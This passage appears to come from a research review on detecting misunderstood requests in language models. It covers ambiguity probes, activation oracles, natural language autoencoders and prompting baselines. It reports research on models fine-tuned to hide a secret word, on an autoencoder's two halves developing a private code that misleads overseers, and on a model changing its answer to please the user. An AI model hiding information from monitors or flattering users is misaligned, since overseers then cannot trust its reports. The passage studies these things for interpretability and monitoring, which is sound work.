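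$$\bar h_j=\frac{M}{T}+\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t\ne s}h_{t,j}\;\approx\;\frac{M}{T},$$

where $s$ is the position of the massive value. If $M$ is 300, a prompt of 10 tokens has an average of about 30, and a prompt of 12 tokens has an average of about 25. Ordinary values are mostly below 1, so a difference of two tokens moves this dimension much further than the meaning of the words is likely to. And since $M/T>c$ exactly when $T<M/c$, a probe that puts a threshold on this neuron is really putting a threshold on the length of the prompt. Short prompts would count as ambiguous and long ones as clear.

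The approximation requires the number of massive values to stay the same from prompt to prompt. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) gives some reason to think it does. Many models begin every prompt with a special start token. In an example sentence given to Mistral 7B, the massive activation was on the first full stop, but it moved to the start token when one was included. In Llama 3 8B, it similarly moved from the first word to the start token.

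If the prompts in Zhang and colleagues' experiment began with a start token, that token's activation was the same for every question, because attention brings in information only from earlier tokens and no tokens come before the start token. Its massive value therefore can't depend on whether the question is ambiguous, and it can affect the average only through $T$.

This explanation is an inference from two papers, and Zhang and colleagues report no control for length that would settle it. The link is also weaker for their other two models. Llama 3 8B has massive activations, and Owen and colleagues found them in Gemma 7B when the prompt included a start token. To extend the objection, someone would have to run each model once and confirm that the massive activations fall in dimensions 788, 1384 and 4062 of Llama 3.1 and dimension 1995 of Gemma.

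There is a more serious difficulty. Length would have to separate the two kinds of question very well to produce these accuracies. If the lengths of both kinds follow bell curves with the same standard deviation $s$, and the rewrites are longer by $d$ on average, the best possible cut-off has an accuracy of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. To reach 90%, $d$ must be about 2.6 times $s$. With a standard deviation of two words, rewrites that add two words would give only 69%, and they would have to add about five words to give 90%. The length explanation therefore makes a definite prediction about the datasets, and anyone can test it by counting tokens. If a classifier that sees only the token count scores around 90%, the ambiguity neurons need no further explanation. If it scores 70%, length can account for only part of the result.

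A probe could also rely on differences other than length. Rewrites contain more dates and place names than the originals. One of the ambiguous questions that Zhang and colleagues print spells "iraq" without a capital letter, and an annotator rewriting such a question would probably correct it. A probe that detected capitals or the phrase "in Russia" could do well on both datasets without representing ambiguity.

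### Evidence for and against the neurons

A length detector would also produce much of the supporting evidence. It would be expected to transfer from AmbigQA to SituatedQA, as the neurons did, because the clear questions in both datasets have added detail, which makes them longer. The neurons also had the largest differences in average activation between ambiguous and clear questions, as they would if their averages included a large constant divided by $T$.

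The early appearance of the signal is harder to reconcile with ambiguity detection. Probe accuracy levelled off before layer 5 in all three models, and Gemma's single neuron already exceeded 90% at layer 2. Detecting the ambiguity in the All-Star question requires connecting it with the fact that more than one sport has an All-Star game, and it would be surprising if two layers were enough for that. A length signal would be available as soon as the massive activation formed, which happens at layer 2 in Mistral. Early layers could also detect a missing date or place name from the wording.

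Zhang and colleagues checked for false alarms by applying the neuron probes to 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a dataset of mostly unambiguous quiz questions. The probes classified between 88.7% and 98.5% of them as clear. This is evidence against the probes responding only to some quirk of the annotators' rewriting. They could still be detecting length, though, if quiz questions tend to be as long as the rewrites. A test with only one kind of question also can't distinguish a good detector from one that classifies everything as clear.

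Steering is the most important evidence for the ambiguity neurons because it tests whether they affect the model's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues collected averaged activations from 100 ambiguous questions that a model had declined to answer and 100 clear questions. They took the direction along which these activations varied most and added it while the model processed 500 ambiguous questions that it normally answered outright, first using the whole direction and then only the ambiguity neurons. They also reversed the direction for questions the model normally declined. In this table, the first figure in each cell is for AmbigQA and the second is for SituatedQA.

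| Model | Answers that became abstentions: whole vector (%) | Answers that became abstentions: ambiguity neurons only (%) | Abstentions that became answers: ambiguity neurons only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 68.8 / 73.6 | 18.0 / 23.8 | 20.2 / 22.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 / 93.2 | 52.0 / 50.4 | 56.2 / 52.6 |
| Gemma 7B | 53.6 / 56.8 | 13.2 / 11.6 | 18.4 / 16.6 |

Changing one to three numbers out of thousands had a clear effect, particularly in Llama, and it worked in both directions. But we would expect changing a neuron with a massive activation to affect the output, since Mistral stops working altogether without its massive values. Still, the effect seems more specific than damage, because reversing the direction produced more answers and the steered replies that Zhang and colleagues print are coherent sentences.

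The percentages include replies that declined for other reasons as well as replies that recognised an ambiguity, because the grader, another language model, was instructed to count a lack of real-time information as a valid abstention. Asked about Iraq's prime minister, the steered Gemma model replied that it had no access to real-time information. Llama, asked for the most-viewed video on YouTube, replied that it could not search for a specific video. Only Mistral's reply mentioned that the answer depended on context.

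Two further controls would help a great deal. Zhang and colleagues compared the ambiguity neurons with larger sets of high-ranking neurons, but not with random neurons changed by the same amount. They also don't report results for steering on clear questions. If steering made a model decline clear questions such as "Who was the president in 1989 in Russia?" as often as it declines ambiguous ones, the neurons would control a general readiness to answer and wouldn't help to detect ambiguity.

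The steering results make it likely that these neurons have some influence on whether a model answers or declines. They don't show that the probe detects ambiguity, because the same dimension can affect the output and, once averaged, also reflect the length of the prompt. A quick way to check whether the probe is detecting length is to leave the start token out of the average. If the probe on neuron 2070 still reached 90%, the length objection would be wrong. Another test is to put a neutral sentence such as "Please answer the question below as well as you can" in front of the ambiguous questions. This doesn't make the questions any clearer, so it shouldn't change the output of a probe for ambiguity, but a probe for length would start to classify them as clear.

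### Queries with misleading wording

A 2026 study used the kind of control that the ambiguity probes lack. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, trained probes to predict what a request requires from an AI agent, on three yes-or-no questions:

- Does it need information from an outside source?
- Does it need calculation, comparison or other processing?
- Does it change something in the world, as a booking does?

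None of these is ambiguity, though the question about outside information is close to underspecification because it concerns whether the request supplies what the model needs.

The probes used the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer, which avoids the problem with averaging. They were trained on 1,600 requests and tested on 920 others, using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They got all three labels right for 92.5% to 94.8% of the test requests, whereas guessing would be right one time in eight.

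Choo and colleagues also trained three classifiers that saw only the text. One simply weighted the words and word pairs in the request, yet it got all three labels right 83.3% of the time. The best of the three reached 86.0%. The wording alone was therefore enough to achieve most of the probes' success on ordinary requests. Without this comparison, the probe results would have made the models' internal representations look far more informative than they are.

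The more revealing test used 220 requests whose wording pointed to the wrong label. In one, the user says a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, and asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests a live inventory that the agent would have to look up, but the answer is in the request.

| Method | All three labels right on ordinary requests (%) | All three right on misleading requests (%) |
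|---|---|---|
| Probes, range over four models | 92.5–94.8 | 58.2–62.3 |
| Words and word pairs | 83.3 | 38.6 |
| Words and character sequences | 86.0 | 35.9 |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1 | 37.3 |

The probes' lead over the best text classifier grew from 7–9 points to 20–24, which is good evidence that they picked up something about what the requests required that the text classifiers missed. But the probes' accuracy fell by more than 30 points, so they had relied heavily on surface wording for ordinary requests. On requests worded to mislead about whether processing was needed, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B was right 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It was 97% accurate at recognising requests that change something in the world, but the word classifier reached 79% there, so the wording can't have been very misleading.

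Choo and colleagues compared the probes with the models' own written answers. Given definitions of the labels and four worked examples, the models got all three labels right for only 54% to 69% of the ordinary requests. On Llama, the probes were right and the written answer wrong for 29.6% of requests, and the reverse happened for 3.6%. The probes probably did better partly because they could learn the labelling conventions from 1,600 examples, while the prompt contained only four. Under one such convention, "find a hotel" counts as changing nothing even if the user obviously means to book one. Choo and colleagues note that other prompts or further training might get the models to write the same labels.

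Their labels also don't separate requests an agent should look up from those it should ask the user about, so a probe trained on them wouldn't indicate which to do. For example, "Which department has the largest number of employees?" counts as a request that needs an outside source. An agent could look up the answer if it knew which organisation the user meant, but would otherwise have to ask, and the label is the same in both cases.

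### Designing a better test

An ambiguity probe needs test questions in which neither length nor wording reveals the label. One way to get them is to split each request into an opening and a question, and combine them so that every part appears equally often in both classes:

| Opening | Question | Label |
|---|---|---|
| My question is about France. | Who was the president in 1989? | Clear |
| My question is about 1989. | Who was the president in 1989? | Ambiguous (country) |
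| My question is about France. | Who was the president of France? | Ambiguous (year) |
| My question is about 1989. | Who was the president of France? | Clear |

Each opening and each question occurs once with each label, so both labels have the same average length and the same average score from any classifier that adds up weights for individual words. To tell the classes apart, a probe has to respond to how the two parts fit together. But the ambiguous versions repeat a detail, and a probe might learn to detect repetition. Testing it on clear questions that also repeat a detail, such as "My question is about France. Who was the president of France in 1989?", would show whether it had.

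The test should also include new domains. Both AmbigQA and SituatedQA consist of short factual questions, while the requests that cause trouble in practice concern emails, accounts and data files. Choo and colleagues set a sensible precedent by keeping requests from five whole domains out of their domain-based training data. A probe trained on trivia should have to flag "forward Alice's Q3 Plan email" as ambiguous when two emails fit the description, but not flag the same request when only one does.

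A deeper problem is that AmbigQA's labels record which questions human annotators found ambiguous, and a model may be uncertain about the meaning of different ones. If a model has learned only about the basketball All-Star game, it gives full weight to that reading of the question. A probe that flagged the question would agree with the annotators but would be wrong about the model's uncertainty, which is what premise 4 concerns. The model could also be uncertain how to interpret a question that every annotator considered clear.

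One method in Zhang and colleagues' comparison tries to measure whether a question is ambiguous to the model itself. It prompts the model to add details that would clarify the question, then checks whether the model's next-token predictions become more certain. Its results agreed with the human labels only 54% to 62% of the time. The method may be poor, or the questions that are ambiguous to these models may differ from those that are ambiguous to people. In the second case, a probe that matches the human labels 95% of the time must be detecting something other than the model's own uncertainty.

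Researchers could label which questions are ambiguous for the model by sampling 20 answers to each and checking whether they divide between the known readings. They should first check, as in the proposed test on company accounts, that the model can answer correctly under each reading. The most useful comparison would then be between two groups of questions that people call ambiguous, those on which the model's answers divide and those on which they all follow one reading. Researchers would still need to match the groups for wording and length, but a probe could no longer succeed by recognising the kind of question that annotators tend to rewrite.

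### False alarms when misunderstandings are rare

Even a probe that passed all these tests would have a problem that doesn't show up on balanced datasets. Half of Zhang and colleagues' test questions were ambiguous, but most ordinary requests are probably clear enough.

If a model misunderstands 5% of 1,000 requests, a detector that is right 90% of the time on both misunderstood and understood requests raises 45 true alarms and 95 false ones, so an alarm is right 32% of the time. In general, if a share $\pi$ of requests are misunderstood, the detector catches a share $r$ of them, and it flags a share $f$ of the rest, the share of alarms that are right is

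$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)} .$$

Lowering $f$ helps much more than raising $r$. If the detector caught all 50 misunderstandings but flagged 10% of the other requests, only 34% of its alarms would be correct. If it caught 45 but flagged just 4.7% of the others, half of its alarms would be correct. The TriviaQA results show that probes with similar headline accuracy can differ widely in $f$. After training on AmbigQA, the Mistral probe flagged 1.5% of the TriviaQA questions, while the Gemma probe flagged 10.8%. If each probe caught 45 misunderstandings, the first rate would give 14 false alarms and the second 103.

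An ambiguity probe is also limited as a detector of misunderstandings because a model often guesses the intended meaning of an ambiguous request. Suppose 200 of 1,000 requests are ambiguous and the model misreads 50 of those 200. A perfect ambiguity detector would flag all 200, including the 150 that the model understood. It would also miss any clear request that the model misread.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. If each alarm prompts a short question, the user gets about three questions for every misunderstanding caught by the detector with 140 alarms. That is reasonable before an agent deletes files or charges a customer, but excessive before it answers a trivia question. A sensible threshold would therefore vary with the action the agent is about to take.

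## Putting the inferred task into words

An ambiguity probe can't show what the model has misunderstood, and a probe for particular tasks covers only the tasks someone has listed. For ordinary requests, a description such as "the user wants the operating income of Meta's Family of Apps segment" would be better, because the user could confirm or correct it. Two recent methods produce this kind of text by training one language model to read another's activations.

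### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built oracles from copies of the models they wanted to read: Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracle never receives the other model's text. Its prompt looks like "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where each of the first three question marks stands for one activation.

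Early in the oracle's own computation, after its second layer, the software adds the activations at the placeholders. If $h_i$ is the oracle's activation at placeholder $i$ and $v_i$ is the activation to be read, the new value is

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}.$$

The rescaling keeps only the direction of $v_i$, so activations from different layers all arrive at a suitable size.

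Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about the instructions in a model's system prompt, such as "What is the assistant's tone?"
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive
- predicting up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations

The questions about instructions come closest to asking what task the model inferred. But their correct answers come from the wording of the instructions, not from how the model interpreted them. An oracle could therefore do well in training without detecting a misunderstanding.

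The main evaluations used models with hidden information. For a game called Taboo, researchers had fine-tuned models to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, a model followed an extra instruction encoded in its prompt, and the oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. Karvonen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, then gave them only a person's name. Oracles for the open models correctly answered about 14% of questions about these people, up from 5% without oracle training, and the Claude oracle reached 35%.

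Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracles often guess wrong, and that nothing in their training teaches them to express uncertainty.

### Natural language autoencoders

Unlike an oracle, a natural language autoencoder doesn't need its user to think of a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed the method at Anthropic and describe it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It uses two language models, both starting as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a single activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.

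If $h$ is the activation and $z$ is the verbaliser's description, training minimises the average squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to smaller errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the share of variance explained, which is 0 for a reconstructor that always guesses the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

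This objective doesn't require the description to be readable, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the score went up. The researchers therefore first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation.

One of their cases looks very much like a misidentified task. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in a Russian reply, the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a non-native speaker whose first language was Russian. They mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five such conversations, each with a reply in a different language, the descriptions named that language well before the model used it and hardly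 ever named another foreign language. The researchers later found faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated responses.

It would have been hard to foresee this error and train a probe for it. However, the model switched languages in all five conversations, so they don't show how often the descriptions would suggest a foreign speaker when the model had understood the user correctly.

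In another case, the user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number, such as 42. The descriptions referred to the reward for even numbers, and to both odd and even answers, with no sign that the model had settled on either. This suggested that the model hadn't misread "odd", though a user might assume it had. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activation at one token. The model gave odd numbers more often, which is good evidence that the description captured something it was using. The behaviour was fragile, though, and didn't appear on Anthropic's public API.

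### Text inversion

The main difficulty with both methods is that activations contain a lot of information about the prompt. A reader, meaning an oracle or a verbaliser, could recover the prompt from the activations, infer what the user probably wants, and report that. This is called text inversion. The resulting description reflects the reader's own interpretation of the request, even if the model under study interpreted it differently.

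Suppose a model misreads a question about Meta's operating income as being about the Family of Apps segment. The reader recovers the original question, which doesn't mention a segment, and writes "the user wants Meta's total operating income". The user confirms this, and the model answers 62.87 billion dollars, which is the segment figure. The check has given the user more reason to trust a wrong answer.

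A high accuracy score would not reveal the problem. If a model takes 90 of 100 such questions to be about the company and 10 to be about a segment, a reader that always reports "company total" is right 90% of the time but misses the ten cases a monitor is meant to catch.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) showed that text inversion could explain much of the apparent success of earlier readers. The standard tests asked for simple facts, such as the currency of a country named in the prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, the better of two methods averaged 64%, the same as a model given only the prompt and the question. Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to rebuild the prompt from the activations. On most of the tasks, answering from the rebuilt prompt worked about as well as reading the activations.

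They also taught a reader facts about invented people that the model under study had never learned. A faithful reader should have found none of these facts in that model's activations, but this one gave them in 12% to 45% of its answers, depending on the type of fact. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, because each type had at most ten possible values.

Activation oracles seem especially prone to text inversion, since about 600,000 of their million training examples involve predicting nearby words. Autoencoders are somewhat protected because their training texts are usually too long to copy into a description. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions sometimes quoted the context word for word. A request as short as the one about Meta would easily fit in a description.

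### Holding the prompt fixed

To rule out text inversion, a test needs the same words with different interpretations. A single model can't provide this directly, because the same prompt always produces essentially the same activations. Li and colleagues suggest using inputs to which the reader and the model under study respond differently, and checking whether the reader's answer changes when it receives the model's activations. For ambiguous requests, one could use two copies of a model:

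1. Fine-tune one copy to treat unqualified questions about a company's income as being about the whole company, and the other to treat them as being about its largest segment. Leave Meta and the other test companies out of the training data.
2. Ask both copies identical questions about the test companies. Keep those for which each copy gives the figure it was trained to prefer.
3. Give the activations from just before each answer to one reader, trained only on the original model, and ask which figure the user wants.
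4. Count how often the description matches the interpretation of the copy that produced the activations.

A reader that only recovers the prompt will describe both copies the same way, so it will be right about one and wrong about the other, scoring 50%. A reader that detects the interpretation should score close to 100%.

Fine-tuning can leave a trace in a model's activations even on unrelated prompts, so the reader might detect which copy it was reading but not what task that copy was doing. One could check for this by adding "for the whole company" to the questions. Both copies should then report the total, and the reader should describe the same task for both.

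Nobody seems to have run this test on interpretations of a request, but the Taboo game is similar. All the models receive the same prompts, such as "Hint me", and only the secret word differs. With 20 possible words, a reader that ignored the activations would be right at most 5% of the time. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) found that four oracles were right between 17% and 65% of the time, depending on the oracle and the method of getting an answer. Oracles can therefore read information that isn't in the text. But a secret word instilled by fine-tuning is probably a much stronger signal than a passing interpretation of one question.

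The results were worse when the difference came from the request itself. For *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with a complete and an underspecified version. In one pair, the complete version gave a swimming pool's length and width, while the other gave only its floor area. The researchers took neutral phrases such as "That means we only need to" from solutions to the complete problems and inserted them into solutions to the underspecified ones, so the oracle read activations from the same words in both settings.

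The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases. It reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing and 57% when something was, and it never identified the missing fact. This would make it useless for deciding when to ask the user. The oracle may not be the only problem, because the activations at such bland phrases might not contain the difference. Training a probe on the same activations would help settle this.

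### Vague and invented answers

In another set of tests, Jakkli and colleagues classed 49.4% of the oracle's answers as vague or generic. A typical answer was that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which could apply to almost any mathematics problem. A user asked to confirm a description that vague would probably approve it even if the model had misunderstood the request.

The oracle's specific descriptions were often made up. For a problem about arranging plates, it described the model as considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". For one about ice cubes in a frying pan, it mentioned fish in a pond and eggs laid by hens.

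In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to fix these problems. They gave the oracle activations from several layers, injected them more strongly, and trained it partly on text that the studied model had written. The biggest improvement came from new training questions. A language model split the studied model's reasoning into two parts and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the studied model's activations on that text.

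They also created AObench, a set of eleven evaluations for activation oracles. One is based on the test with missing information. Another checks whether the oracle's answers differ for identical tokens from different contexts.

| Measure | Original training | Improved training |
|---|---|---|
| Overall AObench score (0 is chance) | 0.244 | 0.435 |
| Avoiding invented details (%) | 68.8 | 84.6 |
| Specificity of answers (0 is chance) | 0.076 | 0.205 |

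The new questions alone raised the overall score to 0.310, but Bauer and colleagues call the capability gains marginal and report that the improved oracles still hallucinate frequently. The oracles they trained for particular tasks matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. A probe is therefore the simpler choice when the candidate tasks are known in advance.

They also argue that Jakkli and colleagues underestimated the original oracles. One task was to detect when a model had changed its answer to please the user. The original oracle nearly always answered "No", so its accuracy was 50%, but the probability it assigned to "Yes" separated the cases with an AUROC of 0.83. This bias may not fully explain the earlier result, because Jakkli and colleagues also reported an AUROC, of 0.60 at best. That figure came from only 20 prompts and a larger model, so the two AUROCs are hard to compare.

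### Measuring an oracle's confidence

A monitor would be more useful if it could tell good descriptions from bad ones. Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways of measuring an oracle's confidence on the Taboo game, using 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. Here are the ranges across the four oracles for three of the methods:

| Source of the confidence score | Accuracy of the answers (%) | AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones |
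|---|---|---|
| Asking the oracle for a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Scoring each of the 20 possible words | 53–65 | 0.92–0.96 |

Asking the Gemma 2 9B oracle for a number was useless because it wrote "100" almost every time. Scoring the candidate words worked best, partly because the oracle's free answers were often generic words such as "secret" or "password". When the free answer was wrong, scoring still found the right word in a third to a half of cases, so the oracle evidently had more information than its written answers showed.

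For the question about Meta, the oracle could score the interpretations "company total" and "Family of Apps segment". But this requires a fixed list, which a description was supposed to replace. Another language model could perhaps propose plausible interpretations of each request, so people would at least not have to foresee them.

Without a list, agreement among samples is the best option. Bauer and colleagues kept only the Taboo game answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but left only 19.4% of the items.

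These results may be too optimistic for misunderstood requests. In the Taboo game, the text never contains the secret word, so text inversion can only produce wrong answers. The oracles usually gave those answers lower confidence. With a misread request, the recovered text may point clearly to one sensible interpretation. All 20 samples could then agree on "company total" while the model was looking for the segment figure.

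### Blind spots

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the same model it will monitor can make it less accurate. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo, each with one of five secret words, and trained an oracle on each copy's activations. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a copy with the same secret.

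A probe could still find the word inside the failing oracles, so the information had reached them even though it did not appear in their answers. The effect was smaller for copies that refused to discuss the secret. One likely reason the oracles failed is that the secret was present in every training example, so it never helped them choose between possible answers.

An oracle might omit a consistent misunderstanding in the same way. If a model always took "operating income" to mean the segment figure, an oracle trained on that model might learn to leave this interpretation out of its descriptions. Training the oracle on an earlier version of the model could avoid this, but only if that version didn't interpret the term the same way.

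### False claims in autoencoder explanations

The reconstruction score seems to give autoencoders a check that oracles lack, since a bad description should lead to a bad reconstruction, but it applies only to the description as a whole. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims in descriptions from an autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B by replacing each with a false alternative and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. The descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2% of the 1,517 claims.

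The true share is probably higher, because a related check succeeded only 28% of the time in detecting a topic known to be in the activations. If the test of claims missed as many cases, the share would still be only about 7%. The reconstruction seems to rely on the gist of a description, so changing "segment" to "company" in a description of the question about Meta might barely change the score.

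Claims about what a model is doing are especially hard to check by reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a false account of an activation's purpose will score as well as a true one if its wording leads to a similar reconstruction.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported a substantial rate of false claims in the descriptions, which further training did not reduce. In one example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, a description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that didn't contain it. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers recommend reading the descriptions for themes and confirming any finding by another method. This is sensible advice for investigating a model,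 but a misunderstanding often lies in the details, where the descriptions are less reliable.

The two halves of an autoencoder can also develop a private code. In small models trained on artificial stories and marketplace listings, Dingeto found false statements that the reconstructor relied on. When an independently trained reconstructor replaced the original, the share of these statements that affected the result fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a code in the Claude autoencoders, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely lowered the score. But a faithful paraphrase of a false statement is still false, so this test could miss a code made of such statements.

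In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims in the descriptions produced by an autoencoder for Qwen3-8B. In a short final stage of training, a judge model rewarded claims it could verify from the text and penalised false ones. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

One of Bazzani and Mossing's evaluations is close to the test needed for catching misunderstood requests. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to the correct option, then one with the square next to a wrong option. If the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square from that question to see whether the answer changed. A judge then had to decide from the autoencoder's description whether the square had influenced the model. Recovering the prompt's text isn't enough, because the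 square is in the prompt whether or not the model relied on it. Performance improved early in training, but longer training and the other improvements didn't raise it further. They suggest that activations may hold little information about how a model would have behaved with a different prompt.

Another approach is to change the model under study. Dingeto added a training loss that kept chosen content readable by simple probes, much as Yang and colleagues had done for task vectors. In a small language model, the probes then detected false claims about that content with an AUROC of 0.95, even when the descriptions had been edited to raise their reconstruction score misleadingly. Without the extra training, the AUROC was 0.51. As with a list of tasks, though, the developer has to choose the content in advance.

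## Whether internal readings add anything to asking the model

Training an activation oracle takes about a million examples and access to the model's activations, whereas asking the model what it thinks the user wants takes only one more prompt. Premise 6 is that an internal reading adds something to what simpler methods like this already provide.

### Cheaper methods

The most direct method is to ask the model whether a request is ambiguous, in a separate call from the one that answers it. The model can also be asked to list the possible interpretations, which an ambiguity probe can't supply.

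Asking the model to restate the task before starting it can also reveal how it read the request. For the question about Meta's operating income, this would help if the restatement named either the whole company or the segment. The restatement can also influence the answer, because it is in the model's context when the model writes the answer. But it may only repeat the user's words, and some models carry out a request when asked to describe it, as Moon and colleagues found with the turtle poem.

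Sampling means running the same request several times and comparing the answers. Suppose ten runs give 46.75 billion dollars six times and 62.87 billion four times. The split shows that the model is uncertain and shows both readings, even if nobody had thought of them beforehand. Rare readings are easy to miss, though. If the model takes the question to be about the segment with probability $p$, all $n$ samples miss that reading with probability

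$$(1-p)^n,$$

which is 35% for $p = 0.1$ and $n = 10$. Answers can also disagree because the model is guessing a missing fact or making careless mistakes. And if it always settles on the same wrong reading, all ten answers will agree.

### Recognising ambiguity only when asked

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of which had the label "ambiguous". In one test the models answered the questions. In another they judged whether each question was ambiguous. This table shows six of the models, working without any reference material:

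| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous (%) | Unambiguous questions it called ambiguous (%) | Ambiguous questions on which it asked for clarification (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku asked clarifying questions most often, but it was slightly more likely to ask about an unambiguous question (5.4%) than an ambiguous one. When Su and Cardie added relevant Wikipedia passages, the models generally asked even less often.

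The first two columns suggest that the models are not very good at detecting ambiguity, although the paper concludes that they detect it but don't show it. GPT-4o recognised most of the ambiguous questions, but it also called most of the unambiguous ones ambiguous. Averaging each model's accuracy on the two kinds of question gives 51% to 62% across the ten models, where guessing would give 50%. With the passages, the best model reached 67%. Some of these errors may be the annotators' mistakes, since they can also overlook a second reading. The newest of the models dates from 2025.

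Such silence is the main argument for probing a model's internal representations, but this study supports prompting at least as much, because all its findings about what the models recognise came from asking them. An assistant's software could ask the model the same question before every answer. The case for probing would be stronger if a model represented an ambiguity that it didn't report even when asked.

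The results also don't show that a model recognises the ambiguity while it is answering. The judging prompt defined ambiguity and asked for the alternative readings, so a model may have looked for them only because of the prompt. In that case, a probe applied while the model answers normally would find nothing, but asking the model directly would reveal the ambiguity.

Asking the model directly may be less reliable for some kinds of ambiguity. When models explained why a question was ambiguous, they mentioned scope (which level or part of something is meant, as in the question about Meta's income) much less often than people did. They tended instead to point out that several people or things shared a name.

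### Small edits to the question

A popular variation on sampling has a language model paraphrase the question several times, then compares the answers to the paraphrases. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detect Before You Disambiguate* that this removes the ambiguity before it can be measured, because a model paraphrasing an ambiguous question tends to pick one reading. In one of their tests, on questions about images, using paraphrases instead of small edits lowered the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.64. Restatements probably have the same drawback. They can show which reading a model has chosen, but they may also give a single reading when the model hasn't settled on one.

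Chen and colleagues' own edits follow fixed rules that don't depend on what the question means. The rules swap a word for a dictionary synonym, expand "who's" to "who is", replace "when" with "at what time", or add a phrase such as "According to the passage". The model answers the original question five times and each edited version once. Another model judges which answers agree, and the detector turns these judgements into a score that is 1 if all the answers agree and 2 if they fall into two groups with nothing in common. The detector treats a high score as a sign of ambiguity.

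This black-box detector needs only the model's outputs. A white-box version uses the model's internals to choose which words to edit, for example by measuring how strongly the first token of the answer depends on each word. The table gives the range of AUROCs across three model families. The averages cover two text datasets and two sets of questions about images.

| Method | AmbigQA with passages | Average over four datasets |
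|---|---|---|
| Asking whether the question is ambiguous | 0.50–0.55 | 0.49–0.58 |
| Sampling, scored in three ways | 0.49–0.56 | 0.53–0.59 |
| Edits, black-box | 0.50–0.63 | 0.62–0.64 |
| Edits, white-box | 0.53–0.56 | 0.61–0.63 |

On AmbigQA, asking and sampling were barely better than guessing. The edits raised the averages, but largely through gains on the other datasets. The black-box detector scored 0.63 on AmbigQA with Qwen3 4B and 0.50 with Llama 3.1 8B. Chen and colleagues suggest that the long passages led the models to commit to one reading no matter how the question changed.

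Access to the internals gave no consistent advantage. The detector did better with access in six of the twelve combinations of model and dataset and without it in the other six, and many of the differences are too small to interpret. One dataset had only 200 questions, which gives an AUROC near 0.6 a margin of error of roughly 0.08. The white-box detector uses the internals only to choose words and still detects ambiguity from the written answers, so this comparison isn't a direct test of internal readings.

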